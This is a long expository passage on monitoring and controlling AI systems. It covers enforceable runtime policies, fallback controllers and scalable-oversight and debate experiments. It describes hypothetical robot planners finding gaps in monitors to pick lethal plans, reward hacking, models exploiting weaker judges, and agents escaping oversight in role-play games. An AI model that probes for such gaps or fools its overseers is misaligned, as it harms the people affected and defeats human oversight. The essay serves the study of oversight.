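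Melo and colleagues therefore recommend filtering the outputs as they appear. A function called the *judge* takes an input and the system's output and returns "true" or "false". If it returns "true", the filter lets the output through. Otherwise, the filter substitutes a standard output for which the judge always returns "true". The judge therefore returns "true" for everything that leaves the filter, and the proof assumes nothing about the network except that it always finishes.

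This filter is very close to a watchdog monitor, and the undecidability results don't apply to it. But its guarantee is only as reliable as the judge, and Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice. The standard output also has to be safe whenever the filter uses it, which isn't guaranteed even if that output is to do nothing.

The guarantee also weakens when the system runs in a loop, with each output affecting the next input. A judge that examines one output at a time could approve an order for rat poison and later the cancellation of a nurse's visit without connecting them. If the loop never ends, there may be no final result to judge. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that stops the whole system after a fixed number of steps, which makes its properties decidable again, though not necessarily easy to check. For a robot, the judge would have to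 examine the whole plan before the first action, because the resident could already be harmed by the time the last action is complete.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita objects in a preprint that the problem persists in another form for finite, halting systems. He accepts that an algorithm can check any one fixed, finite system by exhaustive search, though the search may be impractically long. Chess, for example, has about 10⁴⁴ positions by his figure, too many for any computer to go through. He then applies a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every rule, whether the rule holds in all finite systems.

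The theorem is correct, but a robot's owner doesn't need a guarantee about all finite systems. Gumbau Mezquita thinks a guarantee for an advanced AI must cover them all, because the AI could rewrite its own program and become a different system. But a robot with fixed memory can become only finitely many other systems. The objection also doesn't apply to Melo and colleagues' filter, which checks outputs and would keep checking them after the robot rewrote itself, as long as the robot still halted and could not alter or bypass the filter.

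The preprint's main new theorem concerns this kind of rewriting. Let Φ be a rule that turns each program x into its successor Φ(x), and let P be a safety property. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, under certain conditions on Φ and P, no algorithm can decide for every x whether x and Φ(x) have the same safety status (both safe or both unsafe). The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of having the same status as one's successor.

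He then concludes that even if we know the current program is safe, no algorithm can tell whether its successor will be. This stronger conclusion doesn't follow, as his own example shows. There, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and Φ removes its answers to all inputs except 0. The successor is therefore never safe, so anyone who knows that the current program is safe can correctly predict that the next one won't be. The theorem holds in this example only because it is undecidable whether the current program is safe, but the stronger conclusion is about cases where we already know it is safe. The stronger conclusion is true for some other choices of Φ, but the preprint doesn't establish it for every Φ that meets the conditions.

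Another theorem is that anyone who knows which finite set of inputs a verifier will test can write a program that behaves well on those inputs and badly on all others. This is a weakness of testing, but it doesn't apply to a verifier that reads the code. For example, a verifier can prove from the code that a program which doubles whole numbers always gives an even result, without testing every number.

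From these results, and a related one about AI systems that supervise each other, Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only narrow systems can have a lasting certificate of safety. Much of this conclusion depends on his definition of a general system as one that can rewrite itself without restriction. A very capable system isn't general in this sense if its owner prevents it from rewriting itself or checks it again after each change. He acknowledges that we can't use a theorem of this kind to determine whether a particular system will become unsafe.

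### Watching a program and halting it

Monitoring HaltHarm as it runs is much easier than predicting what it will do. The monitor can let T run indefinitely and halt the program if it reaches HarmHumans, so it never has to determine whether T will stop.

In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what such monitors can and cannot enforce. His monitor observes the steps a program takes and halts the program if the next step would break a rule. It doesn't know what the program will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances. A program's trace is the sequence of steps it takes in one run. Schneider derived three conditions that any enforceable rule must meet:

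1. The monitor sees only one run, so the rule must judge each trace by itself. A program obeys the rule if every trace σ that it can produce passes some test p(σ).
2. The monitor cannot count on later steps to repair a violation, because the program might stop before it takes them. So if a partial trace τ fails the test, every continuation of τ must fail it too.
3. The monitor has to act after a finite number of steps. So if a trace fails the test, some finite beginning of it must already fail.

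These conditions describe a safety property, which is a rule that, if broken, is broken at an identifiable point and cannot be repaired afterwards. A monitor that only watches and halts can therefore enforce only safety properties, such as "Never give a second dose within six hours." "Bring the heart medicine eventually" is not a safety property, because the robot might still bring the medicine however long the resident has waited. Halting the robot for being slow would ensure that she never got it.

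Schneider's simplest example is a rule against sending a message after reading a file. The monitor has two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in the first and moves to the second when the program reads a file. In the second state it allows every step except sending. Suppose a robot sends a resident's nephew a greeting, reads her medical file, hands her a tablet and then tries to message a pharmacist. The monitor allows the first three steps and halts the robot just before the fourth.

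This monitor needs only one bit of memory, and an engineer can check it completely. Connecting it to the robot is the difficult part. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and the rule works only if the monitor recognises them all. A robot might also pass on the contents of the file by speaking or by printing a label.

### Why information flow falls outside

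Such a rule is usually meant to keep the file's contents secret, but Schneider showed that no monitor of this kind can enforce secrecy exactly. Suppose one robot reads the resident's medical file every evening and then always sends her nephew the message "All well". Another reads the file and sends that message if it shows no heart disease, and nothing otherwise. When the file shows no heart disease, both robots read it and send "All well", so their traces are identical, but the nephew can learn about her heart only from the second robot's message.

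Whether the message reveals anything depends on what the robot would have sent if the file had been different. The monitor can't observe that run because it never happened, so the rule fails the first condition. Giving the monitor more speed or memory would not change this.

### Why intention probably falls outside too

Schneider didn't discuss intention, but a similar argument seems to apply to it. The counterfactual tests of intent also depend on what the agent would have done in other circumstances. The table shows what three programs do if the villagers are alive and if they have already died of some other cause. The programs are the factory program that cares only about earnings, its variant that gains when the villagers' deaths end a lawsuit, and a third that can only use the clean process.

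| Program | Villagers alive | Villagers already dead | Intends their deaths? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings only | Poisonous process | Poisonous process | No |
| Lawsuit | Poisonous process | Clean process | Yes |
| Clean only | Clean process | Clean process | No |

Suppose a monitor must forbid directly intended deaths and nothing else. It has to allow the poisonous process when the villagers are alive, because the first program uses it then without intending their deaths. It also has to allow the clean process when the villagers are dead, because the third program uses it then. The lawsuit program does only these two things, so the monitor would never halt it. A monitor that tests single traces therefore cannot forbid the lawsuit program while allowing the other two.

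A rule against poisoning an inhabited village would be a safety property and would stop the first two programs, but it would prohibit the poisoning regardless of intention.

This inference assumes that the monitor sees only the factory's circumstances and the program's choices. Access to the program's internals could change the result in two ways. First, Schneider's steps can be as small as single memory accesses, so a trace could include the program's calculations. If the lawsuit program records the money it will save when the villagers die, then "never count a death as a gain" is a safety property, and a monitor that can interpret the calculation can enforce it. Second, the monitor could have a copy of the program and test it in other circumstances. Schneider excluded such monitors by definition and left open how much more they could do. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's *Enforcing Non-safety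 Security Policies with Program Monitors* summarises a later result that monitors with access to a program's source text can enforce strictly more than analysis before the run can.

The argument therefore counts heavily against a separate box that observes only a robot's sensors and motors, though it doesn't prove that detecting intention is impossible. However powerful its processor, such a box would either forbid some permitted behaviour or miss some intended killings when enforcing a ban on intended killing.

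### Stricter rules as stand-ins

A designer who can't enforce the desired rule can enforce a stricter one that implies it. The strictest rule, which forbids the program to run at all, implies every other rule. Schneider's ban on sending after reading keeps the file out of later messages by blocking all of them. But it also stops the robot from asking the pharmacist about a dangerous combination of tablets, or sending a message that has nothing to do with the file.

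A stand-in rule for intention that kept the full guarantee would be close to this extreme. It would have to forbid every trace that could belong to an intended killing, and a murderer's early steps are often ordinary. The nephew who set out to kill his uncle began by driving to the uncle's house, so the rule would have to forbid the drive. A rule against lethal doses and blades near people would leave the robot useful, but it would not guarantee that the robot never intends a death, or even that it never causes one.

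Schneider notes that several monitors working side by side enforce all their rules at once, so a maker could use one to check doses, another to check knives and a third to check messages. Each can be simple enough to inspect, but their false alarms add up. If ten monitors each stop 0.1% of harmless plans, and they rarely stop the same ones, together they stop about 1%.

### Monitors that edit actions

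Ligatti and colleagues showed in 2005 that a monitor can enforce more rules if it can do more than halt the program. Their *edit automaton* can suppress an action or insert one of its own. Its output must always obey the rule, and it must leave unchanged any run that already obeys the rule.

One of their examples is a rule that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit. Suppose a program that manages the resident's money pays three bills and then records them in an audit log. The first payment breaks the rule until the audit repairs it, so the rule isn't a safety property. A monitor that can only halt would have to stop the program at the first payment. An editing monitor can hold the payments back while letting the program continue as if they had gone through. The monitor releases everything in the original order when the audit arrives, and if no audit arrives, no money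 leaves the account.

This method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call *infinite renewal properties*. An endless run obeys such a rule exactly when it keeps returning to a point at which everything so far is acceptable. The class includes every safety property and many rules about transactions, but not the rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens. A program could close every file eventually but always open the next one before closing the last. There would then never be a moment when all the files were closed, so the monitor would wait forever.

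The method also works only if the monitor can hold back actions without affecting what the program does next. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it. Similarly, if a monitor holds back a cup of tea that might contain poison, it can't show the robot how the resident would have reacted to the tea. This limits the method more for physical robots than for accounting software, because robots constantly respond to the results of their own actions.

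Letting a monitor edit a program's actions doesn't help it enforce rules about intention. Ligatti and colleagues' monitors still see only one run at a time, so the rules they enforce must meet Schneider's first condition, the condition that the lawsuit program exploits.

### Events that a monitor cannot prevent

Not every safety property is enforceable, because some events happen whether or not the monitor halts the program. In 2012, Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, separated the actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. They compared two rules:

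- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units. A monitor can enforce this. It observes the failure, counts the ticks and blocks any login that comes too early.
- The system must deliver within three time units of a request, unless it stops in the meantime. A monitor can't enforce this. After three ticks without a delivery, the system has not yet broken the rule, so the monitor has no grounds to halt it. The fourth tick breaks the rule, and the monitor can't prevent a tick.

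Both rules are safety properties. The household robot has a similar pair of rules. A monitor can stop the robot from giving a second dose within six hours, but it can't make the robot bring the heart medicine within an hour.

Basin and colleagues also gave an algorithm that determines whether a monitor can enforce a given rule and, if so, constructs the monitor. It works for rules that a machine with a fixed number of states can check. They proved that enforceability is undecidable for one richer class of rules, so a designer may be unable to find out in advance whether a rule in that class is enforceable.

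Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, further divide actions by whether a monitor can block them, add them, both or neither. The examples in the table are theirs, except for the clock tick.

| Type of action | Can the monitor block it? | Can the monitor add it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | Yes | Yes | Opening a file |
| Suppressible | Yes | No | Decrypting a file |
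| Insertable | No | Yes | A delay before handling a request |
| Observable | No | No | A clock tick |

Halting the robot after the resident has swallowed poison doesn't save her, so the monitor can only observe her death. A rule against killing her has to apply to an earlier step, such as handing her the cup. In other plans, the last step the monitor can block looks ordinary. If the robot turns off the heating on a January night and the resident is too frail to turn it back on, the robot needs to do nothing more to kill her, but many households turn off the heating every night.

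## Whether a simple monitor can oversee a more capable system

A monitor may be much less capable than the system it watches, even if it can observe the right data and block the right step. How much this matters depends on the monitor's task, because some safety devices work equally well however capable the system is.

### Checking an answer and finding one

Confirming that 83 times 97 is 8,051 takes a few seconds, but finding those two factors from 8,051 takes longer. The obvious method is to divide 8,051 by each prime in turn until one leaves no remainder, which first happens at 83, the 23rd prime. A good mathematician might notice that 8,051 is 90² − 7² and factor it immediately, but someone checking the result doesn't need to know the trick.

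In computer science, P is the class of problems that a program can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) draws an analogy between these classes and supervising AI. People can teach a robot some tasks by demonstrating them. They can't demonstrate a backflip for a robot with an unfamiliar body, but they can still tell a good backflip from a bad one.

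A simple monitor could oversee a far more capable robot if dangerous plans were as easy to judge as the claim that 8,051 is not prime. Multiplying 83 by 97 settles that claim. Confirming that 8,053 is prime by searching for factors takes 24 divisions, all of which must leave a remainder. The claim that a plan will kill nobody is more like the claim about 8,053, because it covers everything the plan might lead to. Mathematicians know shorter proofs that a number is prime, but nobody knows how to write a similar proof that a robot's plan is safe. A single lethal step would be enough to condemn the plan, but a robot trying to carry out the plan has no reason to reveal that step.

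### Simple controllers that take over

In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha proposed Simplex, a design for benefiting from a complicated program without having to trust it. Crenshaw (2008), a dissertation that extends the idea, explains that Simplex switches between a complicated, high-performance controller and a simple, high-assurance one that engineers have verified. The complicated controller normally runs the system, but a safety check monitors the results and hands control to the simple one if they approach a dangerous limit.

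Sorting a million names shows how this works. A fast sorting program may contain errors, so the system checks its output. It confirms that the names are in order, which takes 999,999 comparisons, and that none are missing or new. If the output fails the check or arrives late, a simple program that engineers have proved correct sorts the list again. The simple program might need about 500 billion comparisons, but the final list is always correct, no matter what did the first sort.

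*Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of course slides based on Sha's, gives the usual formula for reliability, R(t) = e^(−λt), where R(t) is the probability that a part works for a time t without failing and λ is its failure rate. If the complicated controller fails once in 1,000 hours on average, it has about a 90% chance of lasting 100 hours. A simple controller that fails once in 100,000 hours has a 99.9% chance. As long as the check catches every failure, the system has the performance of the complicated controller most of the time and close to the reliability of the simple one. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's summary of Sha's paper, reports that Sha argued the simple core matters more than having several different programs do the same job.

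A braking monitor for a self-driving car works the same way. A car travelling at speed v and slowing at a rate a stops in a distance of v²/2a. At 20 m/s with braking of 5 m/s², that is 400/10 = 40 metres. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the car travels another 6 metres. If the distance sensor can also be wrong by 2 metres, the monitor should brake when a stationary lorry is 48 metres ahead.

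This monitor works without any information about the driving software's intentions. It brakes whether the software has frozen, has mistaken the lorry for open sky or is trying to kill the passenger. It will sometimes brake when the software was about to change lanes safely, but that usually delays the car by a few seconds. More capable software gains no advantage over the monitor, because greater capability doesn't shorten the car's stopping distance.

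The monitor depends on accurate information about the brakes and the road. On ice, the car might slow at only 1 m/s² and need 200 metres to stop, so braking at 48 metres would be far too late. And if a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead on a dry road, the car will still be travelling at about 14.5 m/s when it reaches her.

In 2014, the US Air Force began installing a similar monitor, an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, in its F-16 fighters. The system repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would take if it levelled its wings and pulled up immediately, and compares this path with a digital map of the terrain. When the path would only just clear the ground, the system takes control and carries out the manoeuvre. By the early 2020s, it had saved at least ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness in hard turns. Waiting until the last moment keeps false alarms rare, which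 matters to pilots who fly low on purpose.

These pilots wanted the system to save them, so its record doesn't show how well it would work against a pilot trying to crash. The record does show that a monitor with no understanding of a pilot's plans can prevent deaths when it can measure the danger and has a safe fallback and enough time to reach it. The table applies these conditions to four tasks.

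| Task | Can the monitor measure the danger? | Is there a known safe fallback? | Is there time to reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a car before a stationary lorry | Yes, from speed and distance | Brake | Yes, if it brakes at 48 metres |
| Pulling an aircraft out of a dive | Yes, from its path and a terrain map | Level the wings and climb | Yes, until the last possible recovery |
| Preventing a tenfold dose of tablets | Yes, by counting tablets | Withhold the extra tablets and call a nurse | Yes, before the robot hands them over |
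| Preventing any plan to kill the resident | No agreed measurement exists | It depends on what the robot is doing | Unclear, because the last step the monitor could block may look ordinary |

A monitor that counts tablets would be well worth installing, and the robot's knowledge of medicine wouldn't help it get past a limit of ten. But the monitor would guard against only one method of killing.

### Plans that the designer did not foresee

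If you could predict every move of a chess champion, you could play as well as the champion by making those moves. A weaker player therefore can't fully predict a stronger one, but can be fairly sure of losing. Writers on AI often call this idea *Vinge's principle*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't convincingly write a character much more intelligent than himself.

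The designer of a monitor therefore can't list every plan that a more capable system might come up with, but can still predict some limits on what the system can do. However good a chess player is, each bishop stays on squares of one colour, and a robot can't hand over tablets from a cabinet that it can't open. The braking monitor relies on limits like these, so it doesn't have to predict the driving software's plan.

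A weaker player can also recognise some things that they couldn't have predicted. A beginner can confirm a checkmate, but probably won't realise ten moves earlier that a sacrifice will lead to it. A watchdog has to recognise a killing before it happens, since the equivalent of checkmate is the resident's death.

A planner searching for the best plan its rules allow may well also find a gap in them, and closing that gap may only lead it to another. Suppose a robot's planning software gives higher scores to plans that leave it less work, and nobody has managed to make the scores reflect the resident's wellbeing. Giving her an overdose scores 100, a dangerous combination of tablets 98, leaving out her heart medicine 96, and looking after her properly 60. If the maker adds a monitor that forbids overdoses, the robot chooses the dangerous combination. If the maker forbids that too, the robot leaves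 out the heart medicine.

AI safety researchers call this the problem of the *nearest unblocked strategy*. The robot's next plan tends to resemble the one the maker just forbade, because similar plans have similar scores. The monitor can protect the resident only if its rules cover every lethal plan the robot can find that scores above 60.

A robot that doesn't search thoroughly may never find a plan that the rules miss. Suppose there are a million possible plans, five of which are lethal, high-scoring and not covered by the rules. A robot that considers 1,000 plans at random has about a 0.5% chance of including at least one of the five. If an upgrade lets it consider 500,000 plans, the chance rises to about 97%. The monitor's good record before the upgrade would therefore be very little evidence of how well it would work afterwards. Yampolskiy counts shut-off mechanisms and tripwires among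 the limits on what an AI can do, and he reports general agreement that such limits are at best temporary measures against superintelligence.

Gaps in a monitor's coverage also matter when nobody is searching for them. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) considers a monitor that covers 99% of the ways a system can affect the world. If each action is independent, the probability that at least one of n actions falls in the gap is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 63% for 100 actions and over 99% for 500. This formula overstates the danger from a harmless system, because most of its actions in the gap will be harmless too. The independence assumption makes the formula too optimistic for a system that looks for the best available plan, since such a system may go straight to the gap.

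### How much variety a regulator needs

In 1956, the cybernetics researcher W. Ross Ashby published the *law of requisite variety*, which seems to count against simple monitors in general. The law concerns how much variety a regulator needs to respond to disturbances and keep some outcome steady, where variety is the number of possibilities that someone can tell apart. For example, a thermostat connected only to a heater can keep a house warm in winter, but it can't cool the house in a heatwave.

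If 12 disturbances are possible and the regulator has three responses, it can't reduce the number of outcomes below 12/3 = 4. Measured in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities, the law is

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

A watchdog that can only halt the robot or let it continue has two responses, or one bit. If the robot has 1,024 possible plans, or ten bits, the formula subtracts the watchdog's one bit and leaves at least nine bits of variety in the outcomes, or 512 different outcomes. The watchdog seems hardly able to regulate the robot.

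But the formula assumes that when the regulator gives the same response to different disturbances, the outcomes always differ. A successful halt breaks this assumption, because a robot that stops before it acts does nothing, whatever it planned. A watchdog that halted the robot every time would reduce 1,024 outcomes to one.

The law therefore doesn't show that a watchdog needs more responses. It is harder for the watchdog to distinguish the lethal plans, which it must stop, from the useful ones, which it must allow. To do this, it must receive enough information to tell them apart and respond to that information correctly.

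One reply is to limit the robot to fewer commands. With 200 permitted commands, there are 320 billion possible sequences of five, compared with 32,768 if only eight commands are permitted. An engineer checking one sequence a second would need about 10,000 years to check them all with 200 commands, and about nine hours with eight. The monitor could then block everything outside the approved sequences without having to recognise any plan.

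But with only eight commands, the robot would lose most of its usefulness. It might bring prescribed tablets, boil a kettle and call a nurse, but it couldn't cook a new recipe or help the resident look for her glasses. Gumbau Mezquita describes several ways to contain an AI system, all of which make it less useful. For instance, a rigid monitor written in a restricted language prevents the system from taking any action that the language can't express, and a limit on how many steps ahead the system plans keeps it from foreseeing long-term consequences.

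Even a robot limited to five commands needs an engineer who understands the house, because the robot's surroundings still vary. The same command can have different effects on different days. For example, boiling a kettle is safe in an empty kitchen but not beside a toddler.

### How oversight changes with the capability gap

If a simple monitor can't tell dangerous plans from harmless ones, the designer could use a more capable AI system as the monitor. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how much weaker an overseer can be and still be effective. They had language models play games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to prevent this, and they rated each model separately on each side.

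They used the Elo system from chess. If the overseer has a rating E₁ in a game and its opponent has a rating E₂, the overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning, and an overseer rated 400 points lower has about a 9% chance. The researchers also took each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' preferences, and fitted lines to show how skill in each game changes with general capability.

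They then considered *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which in turn oversees a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so four steps with a 90% chance each would give about a 66% chance overall. The table shows the estimated chance of success with the best number of steps when the final system's general rating is 400 points above the first overseer's.

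| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one player who is secretly working against the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose between two answers after hearing an argument for each | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw in a computer program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI system from escaping in a role-playing game | 9.4% |

The debate result looks much better than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. All four figures are extrapolations from fitted lines. The models were also playing assigned roles, and Engels and colleagues caution that a model that describes an escape well in a role-playing game might not be able to carry it out.

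In the debate game, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters gained no advantage over the judges. In the programming game, capability helped the attacker more than the overseer because stronger models more often produced hidden flaws that worked. Their working flaws were no more likely to escape notice than those of weaker models.

In some games, extra intelligence eventually stops helping. Engels and colleagues tested a counting game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and the first to reach 21 wins. The first player can always win by adding 1 and then choosing each reply so that it and the opponent's last move add up to 5, which gives totals of 6, 11, 16 and 21. So a one-line program that goes first will beat a superintelligence every time. The braking monitor has a similar advantage because the stopping distance is the same for every driver,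 but nobody has found a comparable strategy for preventing all killings.

### Capable monitors that ignore what they can see

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, found that greater capability may not help a monitor much even when it can see the relevant information. In the experiments, an assistant serves several customers, and one of them asks for a personal detail such as a delivery address. The assistant replies with either that customer's detail or someone else's. The monitor sees the request and the reply, and must decide whether the reply is a leak.

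Xu measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of leaks that the monitor blocks and the share of proper replies that it allows. For any monitor that sees only one transcript,

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different leaks and proper replies look. It is 0 if they look exactly alike and 1 if no transcript could belong to both groups. If TV is 0.2, even a perfect monitor can't do better than 60%. Schneider's theorem rules out exact enforcement of such rules, and this bound adds how close a monitor could come.

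When leaks and proper replies looked alike, all nine language models that Xu tested did no better than guessing, as the bound requires. When the leaked value was obviously of the wrong kind, such as a blood group in place of an address, a 20-line program that checked each value against a list of valid ones scored 100%, while the language models averaged 60.9%. More capable models didn't do noticeably better, although testing nine models could reveal only a large effect. The best of them, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are also well behind the leading models of 2026.

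The models mostly lacked a procedure, and their average score rose from 58.9% to 83.8% when Xu told them to check whether the value was the right kind for the request. In a harder version, the monitor had to compare the reply with what the assistant would have said if other customers' data had been different. Models that only imagined this alternative reply stayed at about 50%, but models that received one from a real second run, along with a rule for comparing the two replies, reached 90%.

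The comparison rule also had to be narrow enough to avoid flagging proper replies. A monitor that compared only the requested detail caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. A monitor that looked for any difference caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere, but it also flagged 75.7% of proper replies, because an assistant rarely words the same answer the same way twice.

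These results support using simple monitors where someone can write the right check, but they also give a reason not to leave writing that check to a capable model. Two advanced language models had approved an earlier version of Xu's test, but a basic statistical test showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. Correcting the error invalidated three of Xu's findings.

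### Who monitors the monitor?

Somebody also has to establish that a capable monitor works. Gumbau Mezquita imagines a tower of AI systems, each supervising the one below, and argues that it can never provide a complete guarantee. A supervisor weaker than the system it checks can inspect only part of that system's behaviour, so the system could change so that it breaks the safety rule only in the uninspected part. A supervisor powerful enough to avoid this is as difficult to certify as the system it supervises. Adding another supervisor moves the problem up one level, and the top system still has nobody to certify it.

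This is a real dilemma for the watchdog, but the proofs don't fully support the conclusion. The argument about weak supervisors assumes that the supervisor approves the system in advance by examining a limited set of cases. The braking monitor instead checks the distance on every journey, and even in a case it didn't inspect beforehand, the car can't hit the lorry without first coming within 48 metres of it.

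The theorem again assumes that strong supervisors keep rewriting their own programs. The owner can instead freeze a supervisor's program, as companies generally do with a finished version of a model, and then only has to show that this one supervisor works.

In practice, it is hard to verify that a monitor is reliable. Suppose the resident's family wants to know that a monitor based on a large language model misses fewer than one lethal plan in 1,000. If engineers test it on randomly chosen lethal plans, it must catch about 3,000 in a row before they can be 95% confident of that. The plans must also resemble those the robot would really make, which are as hard to collect for testing a monitor as for training a probe. Another AI system could write or grade the tests, but then someone has to check whether that system is reliable.

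Updates add to this burden. Gumbau Mezquita points out that a system that starts working before its new version has passed the check is unsupervised for a time. If the robot changes its software every night and the check takes three hours, the resident must either do without the robot for three hours or rely on unchecked software.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* as a way for a weak judge to use strong AI systems. Two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One wins only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

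In the resident's house, one system might propose giving her a white tablet and a blue tablet at noon, and the other might reply that the white tablet's leaflet warns against taking the two together. The second system has found the warning, so the judge only has to check the leaflet, which doesn't require much medical knowledge.

Irving and colleagues show how far this could go with a debate about how many prime numbers there are in a range. There are 168 below 1,000, but suppose one debater, Alice, claims there are 169. She must also say how many are below 500. If she gives the correct figure, 95, she is claiming that there are 74 between 500 and 1,000, when there are 73. The other debater, Bob, says the error is in the upper half, and Alice must then divide that half the same way. After about ten divisions, she is making a false claim about a single number. The judge only has to add up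 a few figures and test whether one number is prime, instead of testing hundreds.

They also describe the judge as a fast program H that answers yes or no. On its own, it can only calculate H(q) for a question q. If one system can supply evidence x, the judge can answer questions of the form "Is there an x such that H(q, x) is true?", which corresponds to NP. With an opponent who can reply with y, the form becomes

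∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

which means that some argument x survives every possible reply y. With more rounds and perfect play, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues stress that this is only an analogy and that real systems won't play perfectly.

Debate depends on the central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. This holds in the prime-number example, where Bob can always find the half that contains the error. It could fail if the honest debater needs far more computing power than the dishonest one. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes protocols that avoid this failure for some problems, because the debater arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even with limited computing time.

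In a first experiment, the judge was a small program that tried to identify handwritten digits from only a few pixels. When two debaters took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

### Tests of debate

Later tests with language models have had mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar developments in science and technology. About half of the participants started with a mistaken belief. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a conversation with a single AI adviser, which argued for either the true or the false statement, did not improve it. Groups that combined their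 votes according to confidence reached 65.3%.

This is encouraging for human oversight, but a judge who is right only 58% or 65% of the time on questions with two possible answers would make a poor watchdog. The results for AI judges were less consistent. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could have been due to chance. When several copies of the same model discussed their answers, members of a correct minority changed their answers more often than members of an incorrect minority did, so adding more judges didn't reliably correct the mistakes.

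Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps a weak judge. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a second, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, mainly because the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge tested the critic's claims, for instance by trying an input that the critic said would make the program fail. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's argument instead of checking it.

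Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five combinations are too few to establish a general rule. But the pattern fits the example of the tablets, where a critic who points to the leaflet helps only if the judge reads it. They also found that a single critique worked about as well as several rounds of argument, which would reduce the computation the method needs.

The form of the discussion may also need to suit the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes an alternative to debate in which the two advisers work through their disagreement together. In tests with one pair of advisers, the weakest judge did 6.3% better on average than with debate, but two stronger judges did slightly worse. This is probably because a weak judge can more easily check an agreed chain of steps than choose between two sophisticated arguments.

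Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly as a training method. A model trained on an AI judge's scores can start to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its scores rise while its answers get worse. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate against this problem in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model on mathematics problems under a weaker judge, with and without a critic. Without the critic, the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones during training. With the critic, the judge's accuracy stayed stable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%.

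The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs, it learned to write longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but noted that the limit might prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. Debate can make a weak judge more reliable, but designers still have to protect the judge from both debaters.

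Most of these tests used questions whose answers the researchers already knew, but there may be no evidence that can settle a debate about intention. Irving and colleagues note that two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin. If the household robot orders rat poison, a critic might argue that it plans to kill the resident, and the robot might answer that there are rats in the cellar. The judge can send someone to check, but finding rats would confirm only what the robot said about the cellar, and it could still be planning to kill the resident.

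## Stopping the system in time and safely

Suppose the household robot plans to give the resident ten times her dose of tablets, and the monitor correctly recognises the plan. She is in danger until something stops the robot, and stopping it in the wrong way could hurt her too.

### The time available

A halt prevents a death only if

detection time + decision time + shutdown time < available time.

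The available time runs from the first sign that the monitor could recognise to the last moment when stopping the main system would still prevent the death. That last moment can come long before the death. The resident might live for hours after swallowing the tablets, but halting the robot would no longer save her.

Suppose her dose is one tablet, and the robot counts out a second one 55 seconds before it reaches her. If the monitor takes 2 seconds to recognise the overdose and 1 second to stop the robot's arm, 52 seconds remain for a decision. A program can easily decide in that time, but a relative might take ten minutes to answer the phone.

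The watchdog has to be quick enough to stop the fastest dangerous plan, not just the average one. A faster main system leaves less time to stop it, while people still take just as long to read an alert. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) called for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves".

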